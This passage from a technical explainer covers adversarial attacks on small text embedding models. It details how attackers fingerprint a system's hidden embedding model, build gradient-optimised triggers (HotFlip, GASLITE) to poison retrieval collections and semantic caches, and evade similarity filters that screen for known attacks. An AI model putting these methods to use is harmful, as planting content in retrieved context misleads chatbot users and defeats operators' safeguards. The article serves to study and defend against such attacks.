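# Adversarial attacks on small text embedding models, and what local deployment and updated detection patterns protect

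## Small text embedding models and the decisions made from their scores

A text embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get nearby vectors, so software can compare meanings by arithmetic. Search engines do this to find passages that answer a question even when the wording differs, chatbots do it to look up documents before they reply, and some filters do it to flag messages that resemble known attacks. A small embedding model, which here means one with roughly 20 to 600 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), runs on an ordinary computer.

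An adversarial attack on such a model is a text whose vector misrepresents its meaning. The attacker writes the text without altering the model, which computes a vector for it as for any other. The surrounding system then acts on a misleading score by retrieving the wrong passage, returning the answer to a different question, or letting through a message it should have blocked. An operator can respond by running the model on their own machine or by keeping the list of known attacks up to date. The value of either measure depends on where the scores come from and what the system does with them.

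### From a sentence to a vector

The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 dates from 2021 and is still widely used. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2025) counted more than 300 million downloads and over 70,000 appearances in GitHub projects as of February 2025. Suppose a customer of an online shop types "How do I cancel my order?" and the shop's software passes the question to this model.

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2-ds / config.json*, a copy of the model's configuration, lists a vocabulary size of 30,522 tokens. The customer's question becomes nine tokens, consisting of six words, a question mark, and a marker that the tokeniser adds at each end. The tokeniser splits words outside the vocabulary into pieces, so "embeddings" becomes four tokens.

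The model then looks up each token in a table that holds 384 numbers per vocabulary entry, and adds information about the token's position. The table accounts for 11.7 million parameters, just over half of the model. The resulting nine vectors pass through six transformer layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds a weighted mix of the other tokens' vectors to each token's vector, and a small network then transforms each result separately. After the sixth layer, the vector for "order" reflects the words around it, so it would differ from the vector for "order" in "alphabetical order". The whole model has about 22.7 million parameters. At four bytes each, that matches the 90.9 MB weights file in Sentence Transformers' *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, the software project's official repository for the model.

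Nine vectors are still eight too many. Pooling reduces them to one, and the usage code in Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, a copy of the model's documentation, does it by taking the mean:

$$e = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i h_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i}$$

Here $h_i$ is the final vector of token $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 for a real token and 0 for the filler that pads short texts to a common length. The code then divides $e$ by its length, so every text becomes a vector of length 1 with 384 entries.

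The mean gives every token equal weight, regardless of who wrote it. If an attacker can append twenty tokens to the nine-token question, the addition makes up 20 of the 29 tokens in the average, and through attention it also alters the vectors of the original nine. By default the model drops everything after 256 word pieces, so text beyond that point has no influence on the vector. The limit varies between installations. In *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, luciancap001 reported that the tokeniser allowed 512 when loaded separately. A filter that embeds only the first 256 pieces of a message leaves the rest unchecked, but a language model later in the pipeline may well process the whole message.

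Two vectors $a$ and $b$ give a score through the dot product or the cosine similarity:

$$a \cdot b = \sum_{j=1}^{d} a_j b_j \qquad\qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine depends only on direction and runs from −1 to 1. For vectors of length 1, it equals the dot product. In models that don't fix the length, a text can raise its dot product just by having a long vector. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that models that use the dot product are more vulnerable than those that use the cosine.

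The model learns where to place texts through contrastive training, without being given target positions. As Hugging Face describes the process for this model, the developers took 1,024 pairs of related texts at a time, such as a question and its answer or a post and a reply. They computed the cosine similarity of every possible pairing in the batch and adjusted the parameters so that each text scored higher with its true partner than with the other candidates. After 100,000 such steps, related texts lie close together and unrelated ones further apart.

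### The small models in use in 2026

Newer models have appeared, but they have not replaced all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The figures below for EmbeddingGemma 2 are from Google, which developed it. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, gives the size of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and Microsoft's *qwen3 embedding 0.6b generic cpu*, a catalogue entry for a version that runs without a graphics card, lists that model's licence. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model* covers the two Harrier models.

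| Model | Publisher | Parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Sentence Transformers | 22.7 million | Apache 2.0 |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 (text and code) | Google | 270 million | Apache 2.0 |
| Harrier 270M | Microsoft | 270 million | MIT |
| Harrier 0.6B | Microsoft | 596 million | MIT |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Qwen | 600 million | Apache 2.0 |

Both licences let anyone download the weights, modify them and build products on them. Two other models in this size range are Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-nano* (2026), with 239 million parameters, and the 0.6-billion-parameter version of pplx-embed-v1, covered in The Decoder's *Perplexity open-sources embedding models that match Google and Alibaba*. The older, smaller English models gte-small, e5-small-v2 and bge-small-en-v1.5 are still common, and security researchers often test on them.

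Parameter counts overstate how much computation some of these models need, because looking up a row in the token table takes almost none. The gap is wide for multilingual models, which have large vocabularies. Hugging Face's *Bekko Embedding* therefore counts "active" parameters, and lists granite-embedding-97m-r2, a 2026 model named for its 97 million parameters, at 28.3 million.

The reasons for running such a model locally are mostly practical. A system must embed each new query as it arrives, so a paid service would charge for every search, while a local model costs only the electricity and the machine. Small models are also faster. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* lists 750 queries per second on an ordinary processor for a search model built on the six-layer MiniLM, against 170 for a larger model from the same family, though the smaller model scores lower on the search benchmark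 (51.83 against 57.46). Even the larger models in the table fit on a laptop. Simon Willison, a software developer, ran Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on his own machine and found a version that takes up 639 MB.

Choi and Dua (2025), in *Introducing EmbeddingGemma*, advertised the first version of Google's model as private and usable without an internet connection. This privacy claim covers who can read the user's text, but not how that text could affect the model.

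### Thresholds and rankings

A score has no effect until some rule turns it into a decision, and attackers aim at the rule. One common rule is a threshold. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, write it for semantic caches, which store answers to earlier questions and return one when a new question comes close enough. AWS and Microsoft both offer caches of this kind. With $f$ for the embedding model and $\tau$ for the threshold, two prompts match when

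$$\mathrm{sim}(f(p_1), f(p_2)) \ge \tau$$

In a made-up example, vectors have two entries instead of 384, and the threshold is 0.9. The cache holds the answer to a question with the vector (0.6, 0.8). A new question has the vector (0.8, 0.6), so the cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and the customer gets the stored answer. Another question, with the vector (1, 0), scores 0.6 and goes to the language model. Some caches use a cruder version of the rule. They divide the space into regions with random planes and match two prompts when they fall into the same region.

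Duplicate removal works the same way, except that the system merges or deletes a text when it finds a match. In similarity screening, the stored vectors represent examples of known attacks, and the system blocks any input that matches one.

Operators have to set the threshold by trial and error for each model, since a score of 0.7 means different things in different models. In an example from Sentence Transformers, the model instructor-large scores a question about where a yam plant stores its food at 0.88 against a passage on yams and 0.70 against a passage on the Fair Housing Act. An operator who carried over a threshold of 0.7 from another model would accept both passages.

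A loose threshold produces wrong answers even without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues prove that the share of wrong answers among cache hits is at least 1 − p/q, where p is the proportion of queries that the stored answer fits and q is the proportion for which the cache returns it. If an answer fits 2% of queries and the cache returns it for 3%, at least a third of the customers who receive it get the wrong answer. The bound follows from simple counting and is uninformative when the cache returns the answer less often than it fits.

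The other rule ranks passages. A retrieval system scores every passage in its collection against the query and returns the $k$ highest, whatever their scores. These passages often go to a language model, which uses them to answer the user's question (retrieval-augmented generation). Sentence Transformers gives an example that uses Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and a question about which planet is called the Red Planet. A sentence about the colour of Mars scores 0.6115, one about Jupiter 0.4360 and one about photosynthesis 0.1893. With $k = 1$ the system returns the sentence about Mars. With $k = 2$ it also returns the one about Jupiter, which doesn't help answer the question.

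If someone now inserts a passage that scores 0.62, it takes first place, and with $k = 1$ the Mars sentence disappears from the results. The same score would have fallen short of the cache's threshold of 0.9. In a ranking, the attacker only has to outscore the other passages, which may score low on a topic that the collection barely covers. Without a Mars sentence in the collection, any passage scoring above 0.4360 would have come first.

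### Collision and evasion

Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) named the first of the two attack goals in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*. A collision is a text that the model scores as similar to a target text even though their meanings are unrelated. The two vectors only have to be close enough to satisfy the rule in question. As a harmless example, suppose someone asks for advice on watering houseplants and adds a string of odd words that raises the request's similarity to "How do I cancel my order?" above the threshold of a shop's cache. The cache stores the advice and returns it to the next customer who asks how to cancel an order.

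Evasion is the opposite attack, in which the attacker changes a text so that the model no longer scores it as similar to texts with the same meaning. Someone whose question a forum keeps deleting as a duplicate might write "o.r.d.e.r" for "order". A person can still read the word, but the tokeniser now produces nine tokens instead of one. Song and colleagues describe collisions as the inverse of this older attack, and cite work from 2017 in which dots and spaces between letters were enough to cause errors in a toxic-comment classifier.

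An attacker's goal depends on the decision made from the score. Against a semantic cache or a retrieval system, attackers usually want a collision, because it puts their text in front of someone else. Against a screen for known attacks, they usually want evasion. Less obvious uses are also possible. A collision with a stored attack example could get an innocent message blocked, and a seller could use evasion to list the same item twice.

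### Why such texts exist

Training determines the scores of ordinary text, which is a tiny part of what the model accepts. A vocabulary of 30,522 tokens allows about $7 \times 10^{44}$ different ten-token sequences. The training collection for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 holds 1.17 billion pairs, of which 726 million are Reddit comments from 2015 to 2018. Training ran for 100,000 steps of 1,024 pairs each, so it used at most 102 million pairs from the collection. The developers also cut training texts at 128 tokens, half the finished model's input limit.

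This is enough for English questions and paragraphs, because new ones resemble those in the training collection. Most other token sequences resemble nothing in the collection, and training never pushed them towards or away from anything. The model still gives them a vector because it has no way to report that an input is not language, and the final division by vector length makes the vector for gibberish as long as the vector for a sentence. Evasion exploits the same gap by putting a familiar meaning in a form that the training pairs hardly covered, such as an odd spelling or a language that the model was not built for.

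Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the purpose of the vectors. They compare a semantic cache's vectors to the keys of a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short key. In a good cryptographic hash, flipping one bit of the input flips each bit of the output with a probability of one half, so nobody can work towards a chosen key by small steps. An embedding model must do the opposite and give similar questions similar vectors, or the cache is useless. They therefore conclude that semantic caching is vulnerable by design.

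Keeping similar texts close does not force a model to place unrelated texts close as well, though in practice the two seem to go together. A model that tracked meaning correctly on every possible string would make a good cache without any harmful collisions. The collisions come from sequences that training didn't cover. Attackers can search for them because the vectors are smooth. A small edit changes the score by a small amount, so an attacker can tell whether it helped before trying the next one, and an attacker with the model's weights can use gradients to choose the edits. Harmful collisions rarely happen by chance. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, none of the ordinary questions drew a planted answer in the clean condition, but 86.9% did after the attackers added an optimised string of tokens to the end of their planted prompts.

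## What an attacker can know, query and insert

Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can send prompts and read the replies like any other customer, but who doesn't have the weights of the cache's embedding model, see any vectors or know the threshold. This access can be enough for an attack, so judging a system starts with listing what outsiders can do to it.

Attackers differ in what they know about the model, where they can place text that the model will process, and what they know about other people's queries. These vary independently. For example, anyone can download all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but if someone uses it to search a diary that only they write in, an outsider with the weights can't insert crafted text into it. A Wikipedia editor can insert text without knowing which models will later embed the page.

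### Knowledge of the model

Security researchers distinguish white-box from black-box access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can run it on their own hardware, where the operator can't see the trials. They can also compute gradients, which estimate how changing each token would affect the score. An attacker with black-box access lacks the weights and sees at most some outputs. Black-box systems range from services that return complete vectors to systems that return nothing, so an assessor needs a finer scale.

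| What the attacker has | Where this occurs | Attacks it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | A system that runs an open model unchanged | Gradient-guided editing against the exact model |
| Public base of a private fine-tune | A company that trains an open model further on its own data | Gradient-guided editing on the base, in the hope that the text still works after the extra training |
| Returned vectors | A paid embedding service | Search guided by the vectors; copying the model |
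| Similarity scores | A search tool that shows a score beside each result | Trial and error, keeping the edits that raise the score |
| Ranked results only | A search page, or a chatbot that lists its sources in order | Training an imitation on the rankings and attacking that |
| Hit-or-miss signal | A semantic cache that replies faster when it finds a match | Crafting text on a public model, then checking whether it works |
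| Nothing | An internal system whose output the attacker never sees | Repeating the expected query; crafting text on a guessed model and sending it blind |

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so gradients from the public base are only approximately right for the private version. Researchers have studied this situation with image encoders, which turn pictures into vectors. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) considers an attacker who has bought or downloaded the encoder but knows neither its training data nor the task someone else has adapted it for. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) also considers a stronger attacker, such as the model's provider, who has the training data as well. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) sets a harder goal: the altered picture must produce one particular wrong label even after fine-tuning.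 These results may not carry over to text, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but must replace a whole token. Still, it would be rash to treat a private fine-tune of a public model as unknown to the attacker.

An attacker can do more with returned vectors than with scores. With vectors, the attacker can compute the cosine between any two texts they submit, including a draft and a guess at the victim's query, whereas a displayed score covers only the comparisons the system makes. Vectors also let an attacker copy an encoder without knowing its architecture, which is the scenario in *BESA* (2025).

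Rankings reveal less, but still a fair amount. *SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who sees an ordered list of ten documents per query and knows nothing about the model's architecture or training data. The paper criticises earlier attacks for assuming lists of up to 1,000 documents, when real systems usually return five to ten. Even so, a collection of a thousand documents allows about $10^{30}$ different ordered lists of ten, and the attacker can use the lists returned to train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target.

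Zhang and colleagues' attacker crafts inputs beforehand on a public surrogate model, such as bge-small-en-v1.5, and infers a cache hit from a quick or repeated reply. A chatbot that shows only its answers can give a similar hit-or-miss signal, because someone who has planted a false claim can ask about it and see whether the answer repeats it.

An attacker who knows nothing about the model can still copy the expected query into the passage. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this on nine models by adding the target query to a toxic statement. The statement alone never reached the top ten results, but with the query added it did so for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the model (33% on MiniLM).

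### How the model becomes known

An attacker may be able to move up the table by learning the model's name, because anyone who knows the name of an open model can download its weights. Many products reveal the name in their default settings. For example, Open WebUI, a self-hosted chat application, uses MiniLM for retrieval unless the administrator changes it. Documentation may also name the model, and if the code is public, an attacker can read the line that loads it.

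Failing that, the attacker can start with the most popular model, and MiniLM is a strong first guess. The count of more than 300 million MiniLM downloads dates from February 2025. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, gives 255.4 million in a snapshot from July 9, 2026, or 9.1% of all downloads among the site's 3,000 most downloaded models. The newer figure covers only the previous 30 days, so it doesn't mean that use has fallen. theCUBE Research reports about 1.55 billion downloads over seven months of 2026, or roughly 220 million a month. Downloads are file retrievals rather than installations, so a server that fetches the model repeatedly can inflate the count.

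Operators can leave the embedding model's name out of their documentation and change the defaults, but the system's behaviour may still reveal which model it uses. Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, identified hidden models using only queries. Where a system shows the passages it retrieves, the attacker sends 20 ordinary questions and gathers the returned passages into a small collection. The attacker then runs the same questions over that collection with each suspected model. The model that reproduces the system's results is the likely match.

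An attacker succeeds more often by asking all 20 questions about one topic. Questions on scattered topics often have one obvious best passage, so the models agree on it, while questions about a single topic tend to have several similar passages that fit. When the system hid the order of its results, attacks with scattered questions succeeded at most 58% of the time, while attacks with questions about Harry Potter succeeded about 95% of the time if the system showed at least five passages.

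To identify the embedding model behind a system that shows only a written answer, the attacker needs queries that retrieve off-topic passages on one model and not on others. Each query asks the chatbot to describe the context it retrieved, adds a question about, say, George Washington, and ends with a string that moves the query's vector towards Harry Potter on one suspected model. A reply about Harry Potter suggests that the system uses that model. On the intended model, an average of 90.4 of the top 100 passages were about Harry Potter, compared with 3.8 on the others.

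Garra and colleagues report 100% success with ordered results, 94.3% with an unordered top three and 92.5% with answers alone. However, a program that always replied "unknown" would have scored 64%, because the attacker had only 19 of the 53 tested models as suspects and "unknown" was the correct verdict for the other 34.

On Open WebUI, the attack's overall accuracy was 83%. It recognised 16 of the 19 suspects but misidentified 6 of the other 34 models as suspects. Open WebUI uses a language model to rewrite search queries, which damaged some of the crafted strings even though the attacker had first asked it to leave them unchanged. Garra and colleagues suspect that the false matches occurred because the test collection was small, containing only a Harry Potter novel and some computer science textbooks. A string that merely pushed a query away from computer science would have caused it to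 retrieve the novel.

The attack also mistook nomic-v1 for its successor, nomic-v1.5, because queries built for the newer model worked on both. For the same reason, the mistake might matter little to an attacker.

Garra and colleagues conclude that keeping the model secret gives little protection against someone who can query the system. That seems right for the systems they tested, which retrieve mainly by vector similarity, but they did not test systems that combine vectors with keyword search. The answers-only attack took 190 queries with strange endings, which an operator who reads the logs might notice. Identifying the model also helps an attacker less when its weights aren't available. For example, an attacker who identifies OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, one of the candidates, can only buy vectors from the same service.

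### Places to put text

Knowing the model only helps an attacker who can also get text into it. The attacker doesn't need access to the machine for this, because the operator's own software will fetch the text and embed it.

Suppose a company runs an assistant that searches its support tickets. An attacker submits a ticket containing a crafted passage. The company's software stores the ticket, splits it into pieces, computes a vector for each piece and adds the vectors to the index. When an employee asks a suitable question, the crafted passage ranks among the top results and is passed to the language model as context. The attacker has used the support form as intended, without altering the model or the index directly. Researchers call inserting crafted passages into the collection that a retrieval system searches "corpus poisoning". The attack would work equally well on a machine without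 an internet connection, provided that someone copies the tickets onto it.

Attackers can also insert text through public sources. Ben-Tov and Sharif list Wikipedia, open-source documentation, Reddit comments and web pages the attacker has made. On a page that others can correct, the attacker's edit only has to last until the system copies it. Shared folders and uploaded documents are less exposed, but a colleague may well add a file from the web.

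The attacker doesn't need to read the collection either, because Ben-Tov and Sharif's method targets the vectors of the expected queries rather than the stored passages.

They also tried the attack on Open WebUI with its default model. They scattered ten crafted passages containing a hostile description of Harry Potter through the first book in the series, loaded all seven books into the application and asked 20 questions about him. At least one crafted passage reached the top three results for 65% of the questions, compared with 5% when they inserted the description without the crafted text. The attackers had made the passages earlier, using questions from a different dataset. They also had no control over how the application split the books, and in many cases it joined part of a crafted passage to ordinary text from the novel. Retrieving a passage did not always affect the chatbot's answer,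 which turned negative for only 35% of the questions.

An attacker can insert an entry into a semantic cache by asking a question, because the cache keeps the answer for later customers. Zhang and colleagues' attacker cannot edit stored answers or control which ones the cache deletes. The attack works only if several customers share the cache, since in a private cache the attacker could mislead only themselves. To attack a filter that screens messages for known attacks, the attacker only has to send a message and doesn't need to store any text.

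### Knowledge of the queries

A crafted passage needs an embedding close to those of queries that other people will write later. Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish three levels of knowledge an attacker can have about those queries, and the chances of success differ greatly between them.

At the level Ben-Tov and Sharif call "Knows All", the attacker knows the exact wording of the query. For example, a shop's chat window might have a button that sends "How do I cancel my order?", so every customer who presses it submits the same text. This case is easy for an attacker with full access to the model. Ben-Tov and Sharif wrote one passage for each of 50 known queries, and on all nine models every passage ranked first for its query.

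An attacker at the "Knows What" level knows only the topic of the queries. Someone who wants to plant an instruction in a calendar assistant can expect questions about meetings and schedules but can't predict their wording. Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated this with eight topics, using half of the real queries on each to craft the passages and the other half to test them. On six of the nine models, ten passages in a collection of 8.8 million reached the top ten for more than half of the test queries on average. Repeating sample queries in the passage now failed on every model except Contriever, which is unusually vulnerable. Knowing the model therefore matters more when the attacker has to guess the wording.

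An attacker can have a language model write the sample queries instead of collecting them from real users. To promote an invented phone brand, Ben-Tov and Sharif had a language model write 150 questions a buyer might ask, and used half of them to craft ten passages. The brand then appeared in the top ten results for 76% of the remaining questions, despite competition from passages about real phones. The same model wrote both sets of questions, so the brand might appear less often for real shoppers, who phrase their questions in more varied ways.

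"Knows (Almost) Nothing" describes an attacker who wants a passage to appear in any search, from politics to finance. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave this attacker 25,000 varied queries to work from and tested the passages on about 7,000 others. A single passage never reached the top ten. With 100 passages, the attack succeeded for 5% to 20% of queries on most models.

Passages made this way did noticeably better on collections about one subject, such as scientific claims or finance, even though the attacker hadn't written them for that subject. The low figures for general search are therefore little reassurance to the operator of a specialised collection. An attacker can also usually guess what a specialised collection covers. For example, a shop's customers will ask about orders, deliveries and refunds.

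## Building adversarial text with the model's gradients

An attacker who has the model's weights and some likely queries still needs a text whose vector lies close to the queries' vectors. They can search for one on their own machine by starting with arbitrary text and replacing tokens until the similarity score is high enough. The vocabulary is too large to try every replacement, so they use the model's gradients to pick promising ones.

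### The target vector

The attacker looks for a passage $p$ that maximises $\cos(f(q), f(p))$, where $q$ is a single known query and $f$ is the embedding model. Usually the passage also has to carry a message, such as a false claim or an advertisement. The attacker therefore appends a string of tokens to the message, called the trigger, and changes only the trigger during the search.

An attacker who targets a topic has a sample $Q$ of queries and wants the passage to reach, say, the top ten for as many of them as possible. Success on each query depends on the score of the current tenth-best passage, which the attacker doesn't know. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore maximise the average similarity instead. For vectors of length 1, or for a model that uses the dot product anyway, the average simplifies:

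$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} f(q)\cdot f(p) = \bar{q}\cdot f(p) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \bar{q} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} f(q)$$

The attacker computes the mean vector $\bar{q}$ once and then searches for a text close to it. The search takes the same effort for ten queries as for ten thousand.

The equation is exact, but a high average doesn't guarantee a high rank. Suppose two queries have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the best existing passage for each scores 0.75. A passage halfway between the queries scores 0.707 on both and ranks first for neither, while a passage aimed at one of them would rank first for that query. The average works better when the queries lie close together, as questions about one topic tend to. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's topic attacks, the share of unseen queries for which the passage reached the top ten closely tracked the average similarity.

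An attacker who inserts several passages can split the queries into groups and write one passage for each group. Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the best split is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for large cases. They use k-means instead, a standard algorithm that groups nearby vectors.

### Why text is harder to optimise than images

An attacker can follow the gradient in an image by shifting every pixel slightly, but can't do the same with text, because no token means "order" shifted slightly towards "refund". The attacker could adjust the token vectors directly, but the adjusted vectors would match no row in the model's token table, so no text would produce them.

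Trying every text is also impossible. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Morris and colleagues (2024) estimate that a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens allows about $10^{135}$ texts of 30 tokens. Even testing every replacement for a single token would take more than 30,000 runs of MiniLM.

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, point to a further difficulty that mainly affects evasion. A slightly altered picture looks the same to a person, but adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Someone building a collision has more freedom because the trigger doesn't need to mean anything.

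### The HotFlip step

HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018, uses gradients to shortlist replacements, then tests each one on the model. Most later gradient-based attacks build on it.

Let $x_i$ be the vector that the model looks up for the token at position $i$, and $s$ the similarity between the whole text and the target. The gradient $g_i$ of $s$ with respect to $x_i$ gives the effect of a small change in each entry of $x_i$. If the attacker replaces the token with another whose vector is $v$, the new similarity is approximately

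$$s(\ldots, v, \ldots) \approx s(\ldots, x_i, \ldots) + (v - x_i)\cdot g_i$$

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the score as linear near the current text. At each position, $x_i \cdot g_i$ is the same for every candidate, so the attacker can rank candidates by $v \cdot g_i$ alone. One forward and one backward pass through the model produce the gradients for all positions, and multiplying the token table by $g_i$ then scores the entire vocabulary for position $i$.

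The approximation is good for small changes, but replacing a token is a large change. The attacker therefore takes the hundred or so highest-ranked candidates, runs the model on each resulting text, and keeps the best one if it scores better than the current text.

A model with four tokens is small enough to check by hand. It has no transformer layers and simply averages the token vectors, which are

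$$a = (1, 0) \qquad b = (0.6, 0.8) \qquad c = (0, 1) \qquad d = (-0.8, 0.6)$$

The target is (0, 1) and the starting text is "a a". Its mean is (1, 0), so its similarity to the target is 0. The gradient for the first token is (0, 0.5), and the candidates compare as follows:

| Replacement for the first token | Linear estimate | Exact similarity |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.447 |
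| d | 0.3 | 0.949 |

The best choice is d, although the estimate ranks it last. Its first entry of −0.8 cancels most of the 1 from the remaining a, so the mean becomes (0.1, 0.3), which points almost straight at the target. The gradient doesn't capture this because a small change to the first entry of (1, 0) changes the vector's length but not its direction.

The text is now "d a", and the attacker turns to the second token:

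| Replacement for the second token | Estimated gain | Exact similarity |
|---|---|---|
| d | 0.949 | 0.600 |
| c | 0.632 | 0.894 |
| b | 0.316 | 0.990 |

This time the estimates rank the candidates in reverse order. Adding any of them to the current cosine of 0.949 also gives a value above 1, which is impossible. An attacker who trusted the gradient would choose d, which lowers the cosine to 0.6. Recomputing the cosine for each candidate would lead the attacker to b, which raises it to 0.990.

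The finished text, "d b", doesn't contain c, although c's vector equals the target. The search picks tokens by how their vectors add up, which is also why real triggers tend to read like gibberish. It stopped at "d b" because no single replacement improves the score, even though "c c" would score exactly 1. "d b" is still good enough for an attacker who only needs to clear a threshold of 0.9.

Gradients are similarly unreliable on real models. Su and colleagues compared the estimated ranking of replacements with the true one and found that the replacement ranked first by the gradient was the best only 9% of the time. The best replacement was in the gradient's top ten 58% of the time, so a longer shortlist makes up for much of the estimate's error.

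### HotFlip against retrieval systems

Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied HotFlip to corpus poisoning. They group training queries with k-means and build one passage for each group, starting from a random passage in the collection. At each step, they pick a random position in the passage, use the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, and keep the best one if it raises the passage's average similarity to the group's queries.

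In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran this attack with 50-token passages, 100 candidates per step and up to 5,000 steps. Building one passage took about four hours on an Nvidia L40, a data-centre graphics card. Most of that time was spent computing gradients for every pairing of the passage with a query. They cut the time to 15 minutes by processing the work in batches and replacing the queries in each batch with their mean vector.

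The faster method was about as effective as the original. The tests used Natural Questions, a dataset with a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. Against ANCE, a retrieval model with 125 million parameters, an attack with 50 passages reached the top 20 results for 34.3% of unseen questions in the original paper, 34.5% in the rerun and 43.4% with the faster method. Against Contriever, a single passage reached the top 20 for 84.2%, 80.1% and 73.1% of questions, respectively.

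That last figure is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 19.9 points, so an attacker who builds only one passage may need several attempts. Li and colleagues attribute the variation partly to using one gradient in place of many. But for the dot product they use, the gradient towards the mean query vector equals the mean of the separate gradients, by the same algebra as before. The extra variation probably comes from another difference between the two programs, such as how they select batches.

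In their rerun, Li and colleagues measured a 48.4% success rate for a single passage against Contriever-MS, a version of Contriever with further training on search queries. The original paper reported 0.5%, which made the model look almost immune. Li and colleagues suspect that figure was a typing error.

Su and colleagues identify a different inefficiency in HotFlip, which picks positions at random and so can return to one where it has just failed and test the same candidates again. Their method considers all positions together. For a 30-token text and a budget of 150 candidates, it tests the five best tokens at each position, whereas HotFlip would test 150 at one. If none helps, it tests the next five at each position.

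On Natural Questions, this raised the success rate of a single passage against ANCE from 26.8% to 44.4%. It made little difference on Contriever (89.6% compared with 88.5%), where a random baseline reached 74.6%, so the choice of search method matters less on a weak model. These figures count any appearance in the top 1,000 results, but a low-ranked appearance does little for an attacker if the chatbot reads only three passages.

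### Searching with blended tokens

The other family of methods postpones the choice of tokens. Song and colleagues built their collisions this way in 2020. At each position they allow a blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary, with weights that add up to 1:

$$\tilde{c}_t = \mathrm{softmax}(z_t / \tau)$$

Here $z_t$ holds one adjustable number per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns these numbers into weights. The model receives the weighted average of the token vectors. Because the weights vary smoothly, the attacker can adjust them by gradient ascent, as with pixels. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights spread, and as it approaches 0 the average approaches a single token's vector.

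The hard step is converting the blends back into text. In the four-token model, a blend of 4/7 b and 3/7 d has the vector (0, 0.714), which points in exactly the same direction as the target. Using this blend in both positions gives a similarity of 1, but no text contains such a token. Replacing each blend with its most heavily weighted token gives "b b", which has a similarity of only 0.8.

Song and colleagues instead fix the tokens one at a time from left to right, leaving the later positions blended. In the example, fixing the first token as b gives 0.930 and fixing it as d gives 0.854, so b stays. For the second token, b gives 0.8 and d gives 0.990. The search ends with "b d", which scores as well as HotFlip's result. The full method tracks several partial texts at once (a beam search), and if the score can still rise, it turns the finished text back into blends and starts again.

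Collisions built this way moved irrelevant documents from a median rank of 1,000 to around 10. On pairs of questions from Quora, the attacked model classified the collisions as paraphrases of the original question with 97% confidence on average. The paper covers both models that read two texts together and models that compare two vectors, so not all of its results are about embedding models.

Guo and colleagues optimise a probability distribution over texts. A matrix with one row per position and one column per vocabulary entry defines the distribution, and they adjust it so that texts drawn from the distribution tend to mislead the model. The Gumbel-softmax formula approximates the random draws so that gradients can pass through them. Some draws fail, so the attacker draws and tests texts until one works.

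The attack targeted text classifiers and aimed to change the model's output while preserving the text's meaning. Its objective therefore penalises both drift from the original text and unnatural wording. It reduced the accuracy of a news topic classifier from 95.1% to 2.5%. An attacker could use the same idea to evade an embedding model by minimising similarity to a stored example, though the experiments didn't test this.

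In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li and Lupart (2025) revive continuous search in another form. Their attack imitates an existing document, so it needs no queries. They first train a decoder to reconstruct a text from the vectors the retrieval model produces for its tokens, and it recovers around 99% of the tokens in documents it hasn't seen. For each document they want to imitate, they then train a small network to alter the token vectors. The training objective keeps the altered vectors close to the originals and rewards changes that make the decoder produce different words. They cap this reward so that it doesn't outweigh closeness to the originals.

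In tests on six datasets, generating a document took about two minutes on average, compared with seven and a half for the faster version of HotFlip. The two-minute figure excludes training the decoder, which the attacker must do once for each retrieval model.

Li and Lupart consider the two methods comparable in effectiveness, but that depends on the measure. Their main measure counts an attack as successful if the crafted document outranks at least one relevant document. By this measure, the new method did better on four datasets and worse on two. But HotFlip's documents reached the top ten more often on all six. On Natural Questions, they did so for 77% of queries, compared with 49% for the new method. One possible reason is that the new method's training never feeds the decoded text back into the retrieval model, so the text's vector may differ from the network's target vector.

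### How GASLITE works

GASLITE, Ben-Tov and Sharif's method, builds on the HotFlip step and makes it more efficient. It appends a 100-token trigger to the attacker's message. Longer triggers work better, up to about 200 tokens, but 100 keeps the whole passage within the collection's normal length range.

The attacker computes the target vector and has the language model GPT-2 write a first version of the trigger. The starting text matters little, and a row of exclamation marks works about as well. Each round of the search has two stages.

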